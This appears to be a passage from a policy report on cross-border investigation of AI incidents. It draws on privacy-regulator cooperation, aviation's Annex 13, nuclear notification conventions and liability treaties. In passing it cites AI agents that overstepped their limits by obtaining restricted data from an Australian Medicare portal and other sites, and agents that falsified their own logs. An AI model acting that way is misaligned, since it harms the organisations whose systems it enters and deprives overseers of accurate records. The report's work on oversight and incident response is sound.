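Between April and September 2023, an intruder got into 18,222 customer accounts at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. Because customers could share information with their genetic relatives, this exposed data on almost 7 million people, about 320,000 of them in Canada and 155,600 in Britain. The company began investigating on 1 October, after the data appeared for sale online. The Canadian and British privacy commissioners announced a joint investigation in June 2024 and published their findings a year later.

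The Canadian privacy commissioner and the UK's ICO worked under a memorandum backed by a statute in each country. Section 23.1 of Canada's federal privacy law lets the commissioner share evidence with a foreign regulator that has similar functions. The two must first have a written arrangement that limits what they share, restricts its use to the original purpose and requires them to keep it confidential. Article 50 of the UK's data protection regulation directs the ICO to develop similar mechanisms.

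Regulators that investigate together can compare what a company has told each of them and catch omissions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) gives an example. In its first reports, in October 2023, the company counted only 1.1 million affected people. That December it told the Canadian regulator that 6.98 million customers were affected and that intruders had also reached raw DNA data. It did not tell the British regulator until June 2024, after the joint work had begun, and called the omission unintentional. OpenAI's account of the credentials changed similarly, and OpenAI too wrote separately to each body it had affected.

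But 23andMe refused to give the commissioners some internal incident logs and its forensic investigators' report, claiming legal privilege. OpenAI could make the same claim about CrowdStrike's work on the Hugging Face attack. An agent log that software wrote automatically in June, before any lawyer was involved, should be much harder to withhold.

Both commissioners concluded that 23andMe's safeguards had been inadequate and its notices incomplete. Only the British one, the ICO, could fine the company, because Canadian law does not allow such a penalty, according to CP24's *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed to protect user* (2025). The ICO proposed a fine of £4.59 million in March 2025, the month 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, according to its *Statement on 23andMe investigation* (2025). In June it set the fine at £2.31 million, which ICO's *23andMe* (2025) attributes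 to poor security between 2018 and 2024.

Britain probably won't collect its fine against 23andMe. Decision Marketing's *ICO waves white flag in battle to recover 23&Me fine* reports that a data protection specialist found the fine marked "not recoverable" on the ICO's website. He could not tell whether the sale of the company's assets had removed the debt or the company had refused to pay. The ICO says it usually pursues fines through payment plans, insolvency proceedings and claims against directors, which work best against companies with a British presence.

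### When the home country joins

Australia and Canada have already jointly investigated a company based in one of the two countries. In 2015, hackers published data from about 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a Toronto company's dating website for people seeking affairs. The two countries' privacy commissioners published a joint report in August 2016. The company signed a compliance agreement with the Canadian commissioner and gave the Australian commissioner a court-enforceable undertaking.

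The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also took part, and the company later paid $1.6 million to settle with it and several American states. The FTC relied on the SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which allows it to share evidence with foreign agencies. The Act also lets it use its own powers to collect evidence for them, if the conduct resembles something American consumer law prohibits.

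The Ashley Madison investigation went better than those into Clearview and 23andMe, mainly because a regulator in the company's own country took part. The company also wanted to stay in business, which helped.

Privacy regulators could not have used this model in the Medicare case, because they can act only when personal information is involved, and apparently none was. If the portal had held patient records, the OAIC could have demanded documents and shared them with Canada and Britain under existing arrangements. But OpenAI is based in the United States, so the useful partner would have been the FTC. Australia's planned AI regulator could ask the FTC for the same help if Parliament gives it the power to share evidence, but the FTC would have to accept that a badly run test counts as an unfair commercial practice, and it is unclear whether it would.

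### Annex 13: who investigates an air accident

Governments agreed on the basic rules for international flights in the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Annex 13 to the convention, first adopted in 1951, covers accident investigations.

The country where the accident happened, which Annex 13 calls the state of occurrence, must investigate, though it may delegate the work to another country. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country where the airline is based. Each may appoint an accredited representative, usually from its own accident investigation agency, and the representative can bring advisers from the manufacturer. The representative may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, take part in reading the flight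 recorders, receive copies of relevant documents and comment on the draft report.

When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Indonesian investigators led the inquiry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent an accredited representative with advisers from Boeing and the engine maker. Indonesia published a preliminary report within about a month and a final one within a year. The final report criticised the aircraft's design and certification as well as the airline.

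Those dates reflect Annex 13's deadlines. For larger aircraft, the investigating country should send a preliminary report to the others within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months if it can, or issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries normally have 60 days to comment on a draft, and the investigating country must either amend the draft or, if those countries wish, attach their comments. A government that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days.

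Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any court case has to run separately. Investigators must protect cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and some other records from other uses, unless an authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots and engineers are more likely to be frank if their words won't be used to prosecute them. Prosecutors can still build their own case, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

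### Annex 13 applied to the Medicare entry

| Annex 13 role | What that country may or must do | In the Medicare case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | Leads the investigation | Australia | The main record is in the United States |
| Where the aircraft is registered | Sends a representative; leads if the accident was outside any country's territory | Nobody | AI agents have no registration |
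| Where the airline is based | Sends a representative; warns the country where a serious incident happened if it does not know | United States, since OpenAI ran the agent | No American agency has the job of warning Australia |
| Where the aircraft was designed and built | Sends a representative, with company engineers as advisers | United States | No agreed American investigator of AI incidents |
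| Whose citizens died or were seriously injured | May send an expert, with narrower rights | None known | Data about one country's people may be on another's servers |

The warning duty in the third row would have changed the Medicare case most. An airline that has a serious incident abroad must report it to its own authorities, and its government must then tell the country concerned. If the same rules had applied to OpenAI, the US government would have had to notify Australia soon after the company recorded the entry on 12 August, cutting the 29-day delay to a few days.

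Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a "serious incident" as one that indicates a high probability of an accident, and ICAO gives examples, such as a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre. Governments could define AI incidents by example in the same way, with "an agent under test obtained restricted data from an outside organisation" near the top of the list. They would then not need to argue about whether the Medicare entry did enough harm to qualify.

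An airliner carries its flight recorders, so after a crash they are usually in the affected country, whereas an AI agent's logs stay on the developer's machines. Aviation authorities also certify recorders and set what they must capture, but each AI developer chooses what to log. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified some of their logs.

Annex 13 requires any country holding relevant records to share them with the investigating country on request, along with any other relevant information available to it. This duty falls on governments, so the government of the country where the records are held first needs a way to get them. In the United States, the NTSB can subpoena aviation records. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, is not an investigator. The nearest American equivalent to the NTSB for computer intrusions was the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose 2024 report criticised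 Microsoft over a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

Aircraft makers, like AI developers, have trade secrets. Investigators protect them by appointing company engineers as advisers and keeping commercial details out of the report. This arrangement works because a few specialised agencies have used it for decades. An unreleased AI model is more sensitive than most aircraft parts, since a copied model file can be used at once. The log and task instructions carry much less risk than the model file, so an AI version of Annex 13 could give foreign investigators copies of the log and let them observe reruns only at the developer's premises.

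Every airliner displays marks that identify its country and owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers that would link an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. A mark in each web request would have let Services Australia trace the entry from its own server logs. The mark would be less reliable when an agent acts without authorisation, because it might drop the mark or go through another company's browsing service, as OpenAI's agents did at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

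Leading an investigation also gives a government a chance to protect itself. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, many of them with ties to Canada. Iran led the investigation because the crash happened there, and investigators did not read the flight recorders until July, in Paris. Canada had not built or operated the aircraft, so it had only the limited rights of a country whose citizens had died. An AI agreement would need a rule for cases where the government that would normally help to investigate had run the AI agents itself, as in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests.

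### Early warning after Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986 radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. The radiation came from the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Within five months governments had negotiated two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on early notification and one on assistance. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States are parties to both.

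Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must give notice if three conditions hold:

1. The accident involves certain facilities or activities, such as reactors, fuel plants or radioactive waste, that belong to the state or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another country.

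The government must then notify the IAEA and, directly or through it, the countries that are or may be affected. It must do this "forthwith", with no deadline set in hours. It first reports what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then give details of the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the size and composition of the release, weather conditions, monitoring results, protective measures and how the release is likely to develop, and update this information as it changes. Each country keeps a contact point, and the IAEA's is available around the clock.

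The first condition, a government's promise to warn others about accidents at private companies, would be worth copying, and none of the AI texts of autumn 2026 clearly includes it. Governments can keep this promise because they license nuclear plants and require them to report. The American government had no such arrangement with OpenAI. An AI notification treaty would therefore need a reporting law in each home country that covers unreleased models and entries without serious harm. California's law covers unreleased models but not such entries.

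An OpenAI entry into a statistics portal would also have failed the third condition. Under the nuclear rules, the government where the accident happened judges whether it is significant, much as OpenAI applied its own thresholds. Nuclear authorities later reduced this problem with the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Countries have agreed to tell the IAEA within 24 hours about events at level 2 or above. A similar scale for AI could put unauthorised access to restricted data at a level that requires notice, even if it caused no damage.

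Notification duties fail when a government denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country ever gave notice. The monitoring stations at least revealed the release, whereas the only warning in the Medicare case was an email from OpenAI.

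### Asking for help

Under the Assistance Convention, a country facing a nuclear or radiological emergency can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help, and must specify what it needs. A country that receives a request decides promptly whether it can help and on what terms, and may charge for its costs. The requesting country keeps overall control on its own territory and generally protects the foreign helpers from legal claims.

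A similar arrangement would suit AI incidents because expertise is scarce. Services Australia could have asked the British institute for people who had read thousands of agent transcripts. Australia and Canada could agree now to provide each other this help, in a one-page document covering costs, confidentiality and who directs the visiting experts. The experts could work on the log only once Australia had it, because the convention does not oblige a country to hand over evidence.

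### Nuclear liability: one party pays

Compensation is covered by treaties separate from the 1986 conventions, mainly the OECD's Paris Convention of 1960 and the IAEA's Vienna Convention of 1963. Their basic rule, called channelling, makes the operator of the nuclear plant alone liable to victims, even if another company supplied the faulty part. Victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, countries can cap the operator's liability and set time limits for claims. The operator must have insurance or some other financial security. Normally only courts in the country where the accident happened can hear the claims, and the other countries in the treaty must recognise their judgments.

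The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty in 1986 and paid no compensation to the farmers and governments elsewhere in Europe that lost money to Chernobyl's fallout. Governments revised the Vienna Convention in 1997 and added a Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which came into force in 2015 and sets up an international fund for large accidents. The United States and Canada have joined the new convention. Australia signed it in 1997 but is not known to have ratified it.

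Channelling would resolve two difficulties in the Medicare case. Services Australia would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and in a test like Irregular's, the victim would have one defendant instead of an American developer and an Israeli contractor blaming each other. The 1997 texts also cover the cost of reasonable measures to limit the damage after an incident, similar to the costs Services Australia incurred. The Trail Smelter tribunal refused to award such costs.

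If AI treaties followed the nuclear rule, the home country's courts might hear every claim, depending on where the treaty placed the incident. A government that wants an Australian judge to decide would resist that loss of control. Insurers have decades of experience with a few hundred reactors, but they could not easily price cover for millions of AI agents. A liability cap set for a statistics portal would make no sense for a hospital.

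### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The 2025 and 2026 proposals include parts of these systems, but none known to have government backing would create an international investigator with a right to see a developer's logs.

Ezell and colleagues, who recommended keeping agent logs, also suggest that investigators sort causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as hostile instructions on a web page) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstood request). In the Medicare case, investigators might ask how training rewarded the model for finding an answer, what the portal sent back, and whether the model interpreted a refusal as a limit or as an obstacle. Using the same categories would give investigators in two countries a common outline. The cognitive category is the weakest because it relies on reasoning text.

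In RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani and colleagues (2025) propose that governments and developers agree in advance how to detect, escalate and contain an incident in which people lose control of an AI system. This approach is closest to the Assistance Convention and could start with little new law, since officials can rehearse it. But plans for catastrophes may miss small incidents. No one would have activated a loss-of-control plan for a portal that kept working. Yet countries could use small incidents to practise at low cost. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses the earlier decision of when to escalate an incident beyond the country that found it.

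Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) go furthest towards a binding agreement in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They propose a treaty under which developing a model above a set amount of computing power would require close oversight. A network of AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would know the models and the developers' staff before an incident, as air accident agencies know aircraft manufacturers.

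It faces several obstacles. Few of the institutes can compel cooperation. The treaty focuses on preventing dangerous development, so it would need a separate chapter on investigating past incidents. A computing threshold would also miss smaller models. The largest obstacle is the United States, whose government rejects an international scheme to control AI and whose companies developed every model involved in the 2026 cases.

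The autumn's government texts leave the design open. Norway's prime minister compared the institution he wants to the IAEA, but an IAEA for AI would not necessarily investigate accidents. The IAEA inspects nuclear material to check that states don't divert it to weapons, but it has no general right to investigate a reactor accident, which remains the job of the country where it happened. Annex 13, which covers aviation accident investigations, is a more useful starting point for designing an international AI accident investigator.

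### Adding these to a memorandum like Australia–Canada

| Addition | Model | What the departments could agree now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning to the other country | Early Notification Convention, Annex 13 | Contact points, a severity scale, a promise to pass on what they know | A duty on developers to report to their own government, including about unreleased models |
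| Sharing evidence | Privacy regulators | Sharing records a company gives voluntarily, with its consent | Investigators with powers to demand records, and a statute letting them pass these abroad |
| The affected country leads, with a home-country representative | Annex 13 | A voluntary trial on an agreed case | A right to the log, and an investigator in each country |
| Safety findings kept apart from blame | Annex 13 | A promise of confidentiality, subject to each country's law | Limits on using statements and findings in court |
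| Lending experts | Assistance Convention | Staff, costs and who directs them | Protection of visiting staff from legal claims |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Nuclear liability treaties | Nothing useful | A treaty, and laws to apply it in every member country |

Australia and Canada could fill the third column with an implementing arrangement under clause 3.3 of their memorandum. They should legislate for evidence sharing first, because their privacy commissioners have shared evidence since their Ashley Madison investigation. The wording could follow Canada's section 23.1, but whoever received the power would also need authority to demand records from a developer.

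A treaty between these two countries would cover a Canadian developer's agent entering an Australian system, but little else until the United States joined. American officials already work under Annex 13 and the 1986 conventions, so most of the procedures would be familiar to them. The United States accepted those rules in part because American aircraft crash abroad and foreign aircraft crash in America, and because radiation from a foreign reactor can reach American soil. Affected American companies, including Hugging Face, have so far mostly dealt with American developers. The United States would have more reason to want a right to obtain logs from abroad once a Chinese or European developer's agent entered an American system.
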